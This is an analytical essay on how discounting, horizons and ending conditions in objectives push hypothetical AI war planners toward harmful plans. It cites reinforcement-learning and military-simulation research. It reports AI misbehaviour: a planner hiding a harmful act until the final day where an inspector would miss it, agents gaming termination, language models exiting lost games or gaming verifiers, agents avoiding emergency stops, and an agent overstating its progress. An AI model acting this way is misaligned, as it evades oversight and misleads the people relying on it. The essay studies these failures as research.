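C × D × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)))

where D measures how far the starting and final states lie from the steady state. The first exponential describes the approach and the second describes the departure. The constants C and ν do not depend on T, provided that T is long enough. If ν is 0.2 per day, the second term is about 0.14 ten days before the end and about 0.002 thirty days before it. Doubling the length of the campaign leaves these figures unchanged and adds the extra days to the middle.

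Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, use a model of a fishery to show why the best plan leaves the best steady state near the end. In their example, that state has a fish density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. While the plan stays there, additional fish have a positive shadow price because they support future catches. The score gives no value to fish left at time T, so their shadow price has to fall to zero by then. In the final stretch, the best plan raises the fishing rate to its maximum of 5 and runs the stock down. Faulwasser and Grüne show that a plan also leaves the turnpike if the designer gives the final stock a value that doesn't match its shadow price at the steady state, or requires a final state other than the steady one.

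The hypothetical, one-sided air campaign shows the same pattern if the enemy builds 2 new aircraft a day. The planner's 100 aircraft now reduce the enemy's force by a net 8 a day and eliminate it on day 75. After that, 20 aircraft are enough to destroy the new ones, and the other 80 fly ground support. With ten days left, the planner moves those 20 to ground support as well, and the enemy ends the campaign with 20 aircraft. This final stretch lasts ten days whether the campaign lasts 100 days or 1,000.

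A war might not meet the conditions for such a result. The planner must be able to reach a steady state, and in many campaigns forces keep shrinking and fronts keep moving. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) notes that the classical result generally fails without its usual structural assumptions, and studies a weaker version in which the steady state may depend on where the system started. Real planners also rarely find the exact optimum, but this matters less because *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) describes a form of the turnpike property that covers every plan whose score is close enough to the best. The length of the campaign matters more, because for a planner with a ten-day horizon and c = 0.1, the final stretch takes up the whole campaign.

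Irreversible acts are a more serious problem. Trélat and Zuazua's theorem requires the system to be controllable, meaning that suitable actions can steer it from any state to any other, so nothing in it is permanent. The 20 enemy aircraft left over in the example come close to meeting this condition, since the planner's full force could destroy them in two or three days if the campaign were extended. But people killed in the last week stay dead, and a demolished bridge may take years to replace. The theorem limits how long a plan stays away from the steady state, but it doesn't limit the harm the plan can cause after the planning period ends, which the objective doesn't count.

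Suppose a planner can breach a dam once, on any day of a 1,000-day campaign. It would gain 5 points immediately and then lose 1 point a day for 1,000 days, but its score includes only the losses that fall within the campaign. With more than five days left, the planner scores higher by leaving the dam alone than by breaching it at once. It scores highest by breaching the dam at the very end, when it still gains the full 5 points and almost none of the losses count, as in the Last Moment problem. An inspector who watched the first 999 days would see no breach. The same holds for any harmful act that brings an immediate gain, however small, if the planner can still carry it out on the last day.

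## Discounting and limited lookahead

If the objective has no end date, a planner can't keep flood damage out of the score by breaching a dam on the last day, but a discount factor γ below 1 still gives consequences less weight the later they occur. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a water pump failure on day 100 lowers the score by about 37% as much as the same failure on day 1, and a failure on day 500 lowers it by less than 1% as much.

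The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives this number as a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead an agent optimises. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 steps for γ = 0.95. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100.

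### Discounting as a chance of ending

Suppose instead that every reward keeps its full weight, but each evening there is a chance of 1−γ that the episode ends for good. The reward for day 3 counts only if the episode continues past the second evening, which has probability γ². Its expected contribution is therefore γ²R(3), as in the discounted sum. The same is true for every other day, so a planner that maximises its expected total will make the same choices under either objective. Such an episode lasts 1/(1−γ) days on average, which is again the effective horizon.

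Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, describe discounting as a chance that the agent enters an absorbing state at each step. Games that can stop at any moment date back to the first stochastic games, in which the players' moves and chance together determine the next state. Shapley (1953) introduced these games in *Stochastic Games* and required that play end with probability 1, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recounts.

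Reading γ as a probability helps check whether a value makes sense. A daily γ of 0.99 implies a 97% chance that within a year nothing that happens in the city will matter any more. If the designer is discounting to allow for later events that wipe out the campaign's effects, and puts their chance at 5% a year, the daily γ should be about 0.99986, which gives an effective horizon of about 19 years.

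### Steps and days

The discount factor applies to each step, so the horizon in real time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, a planner that issues orders once a day has a horizon of about 100 days. If an engineer switches it to hourly orders so that it can react faster, without changing γ or the rewards, the horizon falls to about 100 hours, or roughly four days. Tallec and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed γ becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter.

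To correct for a change in step length, a designer can raise the discount factor γ to the power of the step length and scale the rewards to match. A daily γ of 0.99 becomes an hourly γ of about 0.9996. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) describes a further mismatch between the step-by-step return and the continuous one. This mismatch matters when the designer chooses the step length or when steps vary in length at random, as they would for a planner that issues new orders whenever a report comes in.

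The correction brings γ very close to 1, but it does not solve every problem with short steps. Tallec and colleagues found that standard methods that learn the value of individual actions collapsed when the steps were short, even with a suitably adjusted γ. An order that stands for only a minute hardly changes the final total, so small errors in the estimates can make the ranking of orders wrong.

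### The two plans, discounted

Plan A, from the earlier example, wins in thirty days and leaves a ruined country, while Plan B takes sixty days and leaves the power and bridges intact. The table spreads each plan's combat cost evenly over its days of combat and gives day 1 full weight.

| Daily γ | Effective horizon | Plan A: combat + aftermath | Plan B: combat + aftermath | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
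| 1 (no discounting) | unlimited | 100 + 2,000 = 2,100 | 240 + 500 = 740 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 87 + 148 = 235 | 181 + 27 = 208 | B |
| 0.95 | 20 days | 52 + 9 = 61 | 76 + 0.5 = 77 | A |

At γ = 0.95, the 2,000 points of harm that follow Plan A count for about 9. A reviewer who read the list of harms would see them all included for the full thousand days, and would have no reason to suspect that the planner would choose Plan A, which leaves the country ruined. The choice changes when γ reaches about 0.987, an effective horizon of about 75 days.

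Engineers routinely choose values of γ on both sides of that point. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning with prior data, uses a formula that sets the effective horizon to one fifth of the episode's length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. For an episode of 365 daily steps, the formula gives a γ of 0.986, and Plan A scores slightly higher. For 400 steps, it gives 0.9875, and Plan B scores higher.

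Such reversals occur in other problems too. According to *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), the range of possible discount factors for a finite problem splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. Raising γ can also change the agent's choice and then change it back. In a simple fork-in-the-road example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent goes left for very small and very large values of γ and right for those in between. A planner that produces the same plan at two values of γ may therefore produce a different one between them.

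Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 can also change experimental results. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that gives extra credit for gathering information with a planner that counts only rewards. On two tasks that require several observations, the two behaved alike at γ = 0.9, and both were effectively myopic up to 0.95. At 0.99, the information-gathering agent's success rate was higher than the planner's by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

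### Why engineers choose a low discount factor

Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the return is finite and the standard update of the value estimates is a contraction, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing that the error falls to 1% of its starting size takes about 460 sweeps at γ = 0.99 but only 90 at γ = 0.95.

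Stability is another, more practical reason to use a lower discount factor (γ) with neural networks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the task should ideally determine γ, but that lowering it generally makes the networks' performance much more stable, even when the objective has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) likewise reports that larger discount factors cover a long horizon better but make learning less stable.

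The most interesting argument is that a short horizon can give better results even by the standard of a long one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the γ that defines success from the γ that a planner uses to calculate its policy. If the planner's model of the world comes from limited data, looking far ahead means relying on the model's errors many times over. Let γₑ be the true discount factor and γ the one used for planning. Their upper bound on the loss has two parts:

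- (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) times the largest possible reward, which is the price of looking less far ahead than the objective requires;
- an error term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as the data increase.

If γₑ is 0.99, lowering the planner's γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the first part from zero to 80 times the largest single-step reward and reduces the factor 1/(1 − γ)² from 10,000 to 400. Jiang and colleagues also prove that a lower γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal, so the planner has fewer chances to pick one that fits only the noise in its data.

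They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. The true γ was 0.99, and the planner learned its model from between 5 and 50 short runs. The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. No single γ was best for every amount, but choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the planner, came close to the best each time.

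This is good evidence about problems of that kind, but the random problems did not tend to have their largest losses late. The largest losses from a ruined power network do come late, so the first part of the bound is then a real loss. Cross-validation would also need records of what followed earlier campaigns under comparable conditions, and few exist.

Later work has kept the general finding but added conditions. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that small or patchy datasets require a lower γ, although this biases the policy. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a low γ is harmful in some settings. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) objects more specifically that lowering γ is not feasible where the task is long and rewards are rare, as when an agent has to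 reach a distant goal. Planning for a peace that either holds or collapses after two years fits that description fairly well.

One compromise is to learn with several horizons at once. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) relies on short horizons early in training and shifts to longer ones as its confidence grows. This helped most on two standard control tasks with delayed consequences and made little difference where a single γ already worked. The test problems were small, but the results suggest that a designer can start training with a low γ without keeping it in the final objective.

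### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Some researchers would drop discounting for tasks that go on indefinitely. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) start from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one with the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists in small problems, but in large ones the agent has to use a compact approximation, such as a neural network, that cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better than another in some states and worse in others, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

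The designer could break the tie by scoring policies from the starting state alone. Naik and colleagues object that this gives undue importance to the early part of an agent's life. The objection seems weaker for a war, which begins once, from a particular situation. Their other criticism, which applies better to war, is that for common algorithms the discount factor γ changes the problem being solved, although engineers often treat it as a parameter to tune. In their example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps, and the choice depends on γ.

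Some researchers recommend maximising the average reward per step over the long run. This objective has no horizon to set, but it gives zero weight to any state that the agent passes through only a finite number of times, which includes every state in the fighting. If the daily costs after the war lasted forever, at 2 points under Plan A and 0.5 under Plan B, Plan B would beat Plan A, but a plan that cost a million points in combat and 0.49 a day afterwards would beat both. If the costs stop after a thousand days, as in the original example, Plans A and B both average zero and the objective ranks them equally.

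Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard that requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. It breaks the tie in favour of Plan B, whose discounted cost approaches 740 as γ approaches 1, while the other plan's approaches 2,100. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same standard to training language models. On tasks with a goal to reach, γ = 1 favours the highest chance of success, and a lower γ favours the shortest route. A Blackwell-optimal policy takes the shortest route among those with the highest chance of success. However, such a policy would still accept the million points of combat costs to save a hundredth of a point a day forever, because it puts permanent costs before temporary ones.

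It is hard to know how close to 1 γ must be. With only the two plans to choose from, the threshold is the 0.987 found above. In general it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which Naik and colleagues say is not known beforehand. Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), a few states can make the threshold very high. One such state might involve a dam that the planner could breach at any time.

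*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies the threshold in games between two opponents who can both see the whole situation. It cites results showing that, when chance plays a part, the effective horizon needed can be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps for a game with n states, or about a million steps for sixty states. This is a worst case, and most problems are probably far easier, but nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing Blackwell-optimal policies in these games.

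### Random and undisclosed end dates

Since discounting is equivalent to a constant chance of ending, a designer could remove the last-minute switch described in the previous section by making the end date random. In the one-sided air campaign, the planner switched to ground support with ten days left. If the campaign instead has a 1% chance of ending each day, the expected time left is always about 100 days, so the planner never switches while any enemy aircraft remain. It never breaches the dam either, because it would gain 5 points now and lose about 99 later.

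If the chance of ending is raised to 20% a day, the expected time left is only about five days, so the planner never attacks enemy aircraft. Breaching the dam now loses an expected 4 points and gains 5, so the planner does it on the first morning. The planner no longer switches strategy, but only because it behaves throughout the campaign as it would have behaved in the last few days.

The chance of ending on each day, given that the episode is still running, also has to stay constant. Suppose the designer draws the end date uniformly at random from days 30 to 60 and tells the planner the range. By day 40 the expected time left has fallen to ten days, and the planner stops attacking enemy aircraft. With a fixed end on day 60, it would have continued until day 50.

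Keeping a fixed date secret is a different measure. Pardo and colleagues explain that, to an agent without a clock, the time limit looks like a chance of ending that appears to depend on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, that state seems to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode, but if it always moves away at once, the chance seems to be zero. In their experiments, agents without a clock often failed drastically in training when γ was 1. This is a drawback for the safeguard, because an agent needs a high γ to give weight to distant harms.

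A random end date prevents an adaptive opponent from timing an attack for the planner's last day, but it gives the aftermath no more weight than discounting does. By the equivalence, a random end date with an average of twenty days gives exactly the same totals as discounting with γ = 0.95, so the planner chooses Plan A.

### A short search and a short objective

A planner can also neglect the future because it doesn't calculate far enough ahead. Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher, named this the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a program searches six plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If sacrificing a rook delays that loss to the eighth ply, the queen appears safe, so the program gives up the rook and later loses the queen as well. Berliner also described a less familiar version, in which a program takes a gain too soon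 when it could have taken it later in a better form.

The chess program's objective is sound, since losing the queen lowers its chances of winning whenever it happens. The mistake comes from stopping the search too early, and a deeper search would correct it. Chess programmers also use quiescence search, which extends the search selectively in unsettled positions. The search window moves forward with every move, so the loss eventually comes into view, though perhaps too late. If the objective itself covers only a short period, a loss after that period never enters the score. More computing power then only helps the planner find higher-scoring plans that still leave out the loss.

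A military planner could show the same behaviour by committing its reserves to hold a town for another week when it will lose the town anyway. Rerunning the planner with a deeper search is a reasonable test. If the plan improves, the shallow search was the problem, but if the planner still prefers Plan A after calculating all thousand days, the problem is the objective. The test can mislead because a deeper search with the same computing time can perform worse. Jiang and colleagues found this in a simulated exploration task, using a program that samples possible futures. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

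The two faults are easy to confuse because some search programs set their search depth directly from γ, usually to 1/(1−γ) steps. For γ = 0.99, that means stopping after 100 days. Unless the planner adds an estimate of later costs, Plan A then costs 162 and Plan B costs 190, so the planner chooses Plan A even though the full discounted sum favours Plan B at the same γ.

### Whether uncertainty justifies discounting

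A more principled defence of discounting is that forecasts become less reliable further into the future. A military staff may know fairly well what a strike will do to the electricity supply next week, but its forecast of the city's politics in three years is close to guesswork. A planner that gave that forecast full weight could accept heavy losses now for a benefit that never comes. The results of Jiang and colleagues support this concern, and Rathnam and colleagues report that a reduced or zero discount factor is common in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly where data are scarce.

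γ discounts harm by its delay alone, regardless of how predictable the harm is. People know from long experience what unexploded shells do after a war, but they have little basis for predicting whether a new coalition government will last. With γ = 0.99 per day, harm on day 400 from either the shells or the government's collapse counts for about 2% of its size. The aftermath may also turn out better or worse than forecast, but discounting can only reduce the weight it is given.

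Rathnam and colleagues make this objection precise by proving that lowering γ produces the same best policy as keeping γ and blending every forecast with one fixed forecast, used for all situations and actions. The planner then behaves as if its choices affected what happens next less than they do according to the data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 gives the fixed forecast a weight of about 4% at each step. This has the same effect as adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones, about 42 for an action observed 1,000 times and 0.4 for an action observed ten times. The correction is therefore largest, in absolute terms, for the actions with the most evidence. In their experiments, adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action worked better than lowering γ.

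A designer can instead put the uncertainty into the forecast, by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and keeping γ close to 1. The discount factor could also vary with the situation, an approach that *AdaGamma* (2026) develops for reinforcement learning. The planner could then discount guesses about politics heavily without discounting forecasts about shells. But somebody has to decide which forecasts deserve trust, and the planner gains a reason to choose plans whose harm falls in the heavily discounted category.

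## When the planner can influence when scoring ends

A planner can often delay or hasten a ceasefire, but it can't move a fixed end date such as day 30. If the episode ends at a ceasefire, the length of the war becomes one of the planner's choices. Taylor's fights to the finish also ended with an event, but a side could bring it about only by wiping out a force. There are many more ways to meet the condition "combat has ceased".

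### Costs per day and points per day

Since a terminal state is worth zero, the planner gains by ending the episode if continuing is worth less than zero, and by keeping it open if continuing is worth more. Suppose that up to 100 days remain and that the planner has three options, with no discounting:

| | Fighting scores −3 a day | Fighting scores +3 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a weak truce today | 0 | 0 |
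| Negotiate a lasting settlement, 20 days | −60 | +60 |
| Fight for all 100 days | −300 | +300 |

The lasting settlement comes second in both columns, so the planner never chooses it.

In an episode of fixed length, adding the same number to every day's reward doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan's total rises equally. Here, adding 6 points a day moves the planner from the left column to the right one, so it goes from signing anything to signing nothing. A designer can make such a change by accident. In *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for training air-combat agents, the reward is a weighted sum of many terms, including survival, missile launches and the final win or loss. An episode can end when the learning agents have lost all their aircraft, so adjusting one weight could change whether they score more by prolonging the fight.

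A bonus for ending the war would help only if it rewarded the settlement more than the weak truce. In the left column, a bonus for any ceasefire leaves the weak truce 60 points ahead of the settlement, however large the bonus is.

### The bias in imitation learning

Researchers have measured this effect most directly in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a second network estimates D, the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Engineers have used two formulas for that reward, −log(1 − D) and log D. Both rank actions in the same order, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative.

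Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that it is not. With the positive formula, an agent can collect reward by moving in loops near the expert's path without ever finishing the task. A simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations. The same formula helped Hopper, the one-legged robot, whose episode ends if it falls into a bad position. When Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action, which removed all information about the expert, Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score because it kept collecting reward as long as it stayed upright.

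Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when an agent earns more by looping than by finishing its task. Their agent follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between a wasted action, which earns nothing, and an expert action, which earns the usual reward. Looping earns at least as much as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or when γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about fifty times as much as the final step. They call this preference for looping survival bias. The negative reward formula produces termination bias, in which the agent ends the episode as quickly as it can, whether or not it completes the task.

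Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to learn a reward for the state after the end, based on whether the expert's demonstrations lead there, rather than treat the end as worth zero. With this method, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks. Jena and colleagues found that the learned reward attaches to ending itself, however the episode ends. In one of their test environments, the agent must open the red door out of four coloured doors, but opening any of them ends the episode. Agents using the remedy settled on inferior policies in environments like this one. Jena and colleagues did better with a formula that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D), although they tested it only in small grid worlds. A condition that ends scoring at a ceasefire has the same weakness if it treats every kind of ceasefire alike.

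### Agents that leave a game or keep it open

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 points when its health rises or falls. In 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes, the agent ended the game by entering lava. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas an agent dying of thirst or in combat loses points as its health falls.

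Late in a game, few achievements remain. Discounting also means that recovering a unit of health later doesn't fully offset its loss, so continuing can be worth slightly less than zero. This arithmetic explains the behaviour well enough, though Naderi and colleagues describe such states as depressed. Just before the agent entered lava, its value estimate was negative in about 72% of cases, although the agent had full health in 57%. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for any death, the behaviour disappeared and the agent got better at the two hardest achievements. But a penalty would also discourage carelessness near lava, so the negative estimates are better evidence of why the first agent went in.

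Some language models have also chosen to leave a game they could not win. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, gave three models a written description of a lost game of tic-tac-toe and a list of commands, one of which ended the session. When instructed never to consider a losing move, OpenAI's o1 chose to exit in 55% of runs, its o3-mini in 66% and DeepSeek's r1 in 51%. None exited under the other five instructions, one of which was simply to win. The models only stated what they would do, in a single reply, and all three are now old. Coding models have actually ended programs early, which *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists among the ways they have obtained passing scores without a correct solution.

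Other agents keep the episode from ending. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* recounts a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a learned reward function gave points for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Another program, which played Tetris badly, paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it and left it paused.

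A similar problem arises when a person can interrupt a machine. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the episode ended whenever a human expert pressed an emergency stop. The agent received no penalty for being stopped, but it learned to avoid stops because they cut off all its later rewards. Its success rate collapsed. The paper's solution is to record the stop as truncation, not as a terminal state. If a commander can suspend operations, a campaign planner would need the same treatment.

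A more ambitious approach is to remove the agent's interest in how long the episode lasts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on agents that don't resist being shut down. In their games, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. Training rewards it for bringing about each possible length equally often, and for collecting as many coins as it can within each length. A war planner trained this way would have no reason to rush into a bad truce or to prolong the fighting. It would also have no reason to prefer a short war to a long one, though most governments would want it to.

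### Four ways to make combat cease

Suppose the planner loses 3 points for every day of fighting and the episode ends when "combat has ceased". The simplest way to stop losing points is a ceasefire that soon lapses. If scoring stops when the ceasefire is signed, a truce that holds for a weekend scores the same as one that holds for thirty years. Agreeing on who patrols the line may take weeks, and the planner loses 3 points for every day of talks and gains none in return. The planner can also promise anything due after the signing, because breaking the promise doesn't affect the score.

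Fighting may also stop because nobody is left to direct it, and destroying the enemy's command can be quicker than negotiating with it. But the people killed may be the only ones who could have ordered scattered units to hand in their weapons. The planner assigns no value to having someone to negotiate with after the war, for the same reason it assigned none to the water pumps. Phase III of the Iraq plan had a similar end state, but a Phase IV was to follow it.

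Nobody can identify the last shot of a war when it happens, so a practical condition for ending scoring needs a number, such as fewer than ten attacks a day for a week. The planner can satisfy this with nine attacks a day. It can also concentrate its operations before the week begins, or switch to a blockade that starves a town without an attack. A planner that gains from fighting can keep scoring from ending by provoking a tenth attack whenever the count falls to nine.

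The planner can also pass the fighting to someone else. If the episode's end depends only on clashes between the two national armies stopping, the planner can end it by withdrawing its own units and arming a militia, while the violence continues in the same villages. This would be hard to spot in a review because it looks like an ordinary handover to local forces. Counting clashes involving any armed group would prevent this as long as someone kept the list of groups up to date.

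### Waiting until the position is quiet

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with missing constraints. A designer can correct a flawed reward by changing what the agent is rewarded for, and a missing constraint by tightening the rules. For a war, the designer could either give each kind of ending its own value, which a later section covers, or make the condition "combat has ceased" harder to satisfy.

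Chess programs use a stopping rule of the stricter kind in quiescence search, which the previous section mentioned. It works as follows:

1. The program searches each line of play to its normal depth, say six plies.
2. It checks whether the position there is quiet. A common test is whether a capture is available that would greatly change the balance of pieces.
3. If the position is quiet, the program estimates its value, for example by counting the pieces.
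4. If it isn't, the program searches further, but usually only through captures and recaptures, which limits the extra work.
5. When it reaches a quiet position or a set limit, it estimates the value there and passes it back up the line.

Suppose the sixth ply is a queen taking a pawn. Counting material at that point gives a gain of one pawn. The extended search includes the next move, on which the opponent can take the queen. A queen is conventionally worth nine pawns, so the line now scores as a loss of eight.

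A similar rule for a campaign could end the episode only after a ceasefire has held for 180 days, and restart the count after any breach. Harm during those days has to count in the score, or the extra days change nothing. With a 90-day period, Plan A from the earlier example (100 in combat, then 2 a day) still scores better than Plan B (240, then 0.5 a day), with total harm of 280 against 285. With 180 days, Plan B scores better, with 330 against 460.

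The rule discourages ceasefires that lapse within 180 days and gives the planner a reason to leave the enemy with a leader who can sign an agreement and enforce it. It does little about violence that stays below the threshold or is committed by groups that aren't counted, since both can continue for 180 days as easily as for seven.

The comparison with chess also shows two weaknesses in the ceasefire rule. A chess program stops at a quiet position because it can estimate the value there more reliably, but the ceasefire rule still gives day 181 a value of zero. The rule also depends only on recent events, whereas chess programs usually test for quiet by checking which captures are possible next. A rule closer to the chess test would check whether the heavy weapons are in guarded stores, whether the militias have disbanded, and whether anyone could restart the war within a week.

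### Whether such a rule would work in a war

The rule requires less postwar modeling than estimating the whole peace would, because monitors can observe whether a ceasefire is holding. But the planner chooses its targets long before the ceasefire, so to prefer a plan whose ceasefire will last, it has to predict at least the first 180 days of peace.

A real war happens only once, so the planner would have to learn this in a simulator. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), a study of command and control, notes that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in a simulator to raise their reward, and that this can help designers find and fix them. Designers could test a stopping rule the same way, by training an agent against it and checking whether the outcomes that satisfy the rule are really peace. This is probably the easiest test to run,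 but it can find only the loopholes that an agent can exploit in the simulator.

An adaptive opponent is a harder problem, because an enemy that knows the rule can keep quiet for 180 days, rearm, and attack on day 181. The planner also has less and less reason to keep reserves as the period runs out, which is another end effect. Keeping the length of the period secret would make the attack harder to time. The restart clause also gives small groups a lot of leverage. If the planner loses 3 points for every day the episode stays open, a single mortar attack on day 179 restarts the count and loses it more than 500 points, so it would concede almost anything worth less than that to prevent one. Tolerating a few attacks reduces this leverage but brings back the problem of the threshold. Checking weapons seems more robust than checking behaviour, since an enemy that has given up its artillery can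 do less on day 181, though it may have hidden some.

The length of the period, the number of attacks to tolerate and the list of armed groups are all political choices. Somebody also has to certify that the condition holds, and it shouldn't be the planner. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a language-model agent through 54 cycles of work on a task whose success depended on simulated users. The agent reported an improvement every time, but in 56% of the cycles the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A second model read all the work, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse. It made no false acceptances on a different task, where the work itself contained the evidence of success. This is a small pilot study in a preliminary draft, but its distinction between the two tasks applies to a ceasefire, because the evidence that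 one is holding lies outside the planner's reports. Monitors would need their own access to the front line. If they find after day 180 that the war has resumed, they can reopen the scoring, but the planner will already have chosen its targets under the old rule.

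## Where scoring stops in existing military planning systems

Most of the planners in the earlier sections are hypothetical or come from games and robotics, but researchers at US military laboratories and schools have published the scoring rules they use to train agents in simulated battles. Agents earn nearly all their points by destroying units and taking ground.

### A riverbed crossing

TigerClaw is a US Army scenario that the Army Research Laboratory built in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A Blue armoured force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat the Red force on the other side. In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022) gave their agent 10 points for crossing and 10 for each Red unit it destroyed, and took away 10 for retreating and 10 for each Blue unit it lost. They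 describe Red as occupying a neutral city, but the score does not depend on what happens to the city.

A simulation can continue after an agent has no more points to earn. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) plotted a trained agent's orders during one battle. Blue destroyed most of the Red force in the first 100 steps, and the agent then ordered its units to do nothing. As the first section explained, an objective can stop offering points in this way even without a stopping rule.

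The score also leaves out the next stage of the same operation. Blue crosses to prepare the way for a larger force, which will then pass through Blue's position. One of Waytowich and colleagues' agents, trained without a human example, lost an average of 13.57 Blue units and destroyed 15.02 Red ones. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which uses the same scenario to test plans written by a language model, lists 16 Blue units and 17 Red ones. If the forces were the same, that agent had two or three units left to hold the crossing, yet the losses on both sides still added about 14 points to its score. Lack of skill probably explains most of Blue's losses, since an agent that learned from a human's example lost only 2.94 units.

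*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* describes a related problem in which learned policies sacrifice units if this raises the final score, which a human commander might not accept. The Army researchers therefore penalise losses, but they say the penalty is hard to balance against the other goals.

### The published scores

The same paper describes a second version of TigerClaw in OpSim, a military simulator that staffs can use to compare plans. The Naval Postgraduate School has its own simulator, Atlatl, a simple wargame on a hexagonal grid. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a dissertation on scaling up learning agents for wargames, describes Atlatl's scoring in detail.

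| System | What earns or loses points | Length and ending | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw in StarCraft II | +10 for crossing, −10 for retreating; +10 per Red unit destroyed, −10 per Blue unit lost | about 270 to 625 steps on average; ending rule not given | not given |
| National Training Center map in StarCraft II | +10 per Red unit destroyed, −10 per Blue unit lost | about 270 to 300 steps on average; ending rule not given | not given |
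| TigerClaw in OpSim | +1 per enemy destroyed, +0.5 per enemy damaged; the same amounts subtracted for friendly units; −0.01 per km from the goal at each step | about 8 hours of simulated time; ending rule not given | not given |
| Atlatl | +1 per point of damage done, −1 per point suffered; 24 points per phase, divided among the cities, to whoever controls them | fixed at four phases per hexagon of board length, so 20 on a 5×5 board | 0.93 |
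| COA-GPT | the TigerClaw score, with casualties on each side reported separately | one set of orders, which holds until the battle ends or a new plan replaces it | none, since the language model does not maximise a return |

"Not given" means the researchers' descriptions of the reward and training don't include the figure. The step counts are their total training steps divided by the number of battles. The eight-hour figure comes from a statement that thirty runs of the mission would take 240 hours in real time.

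When the rule for ending an episode isn't stated, readers can miss an incentive it creates. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), which trains an agent for a strategy game with no military purpose, does state its rule. The agent gains 10 points for winning, loses 10 for any other declared ending, and gets zero if time runs out. A losing agent can therefore avoid the 10-point penalty by holding out until the time limit. Nobody can check TigerClaw for a similar effect without knowing how its battles end.

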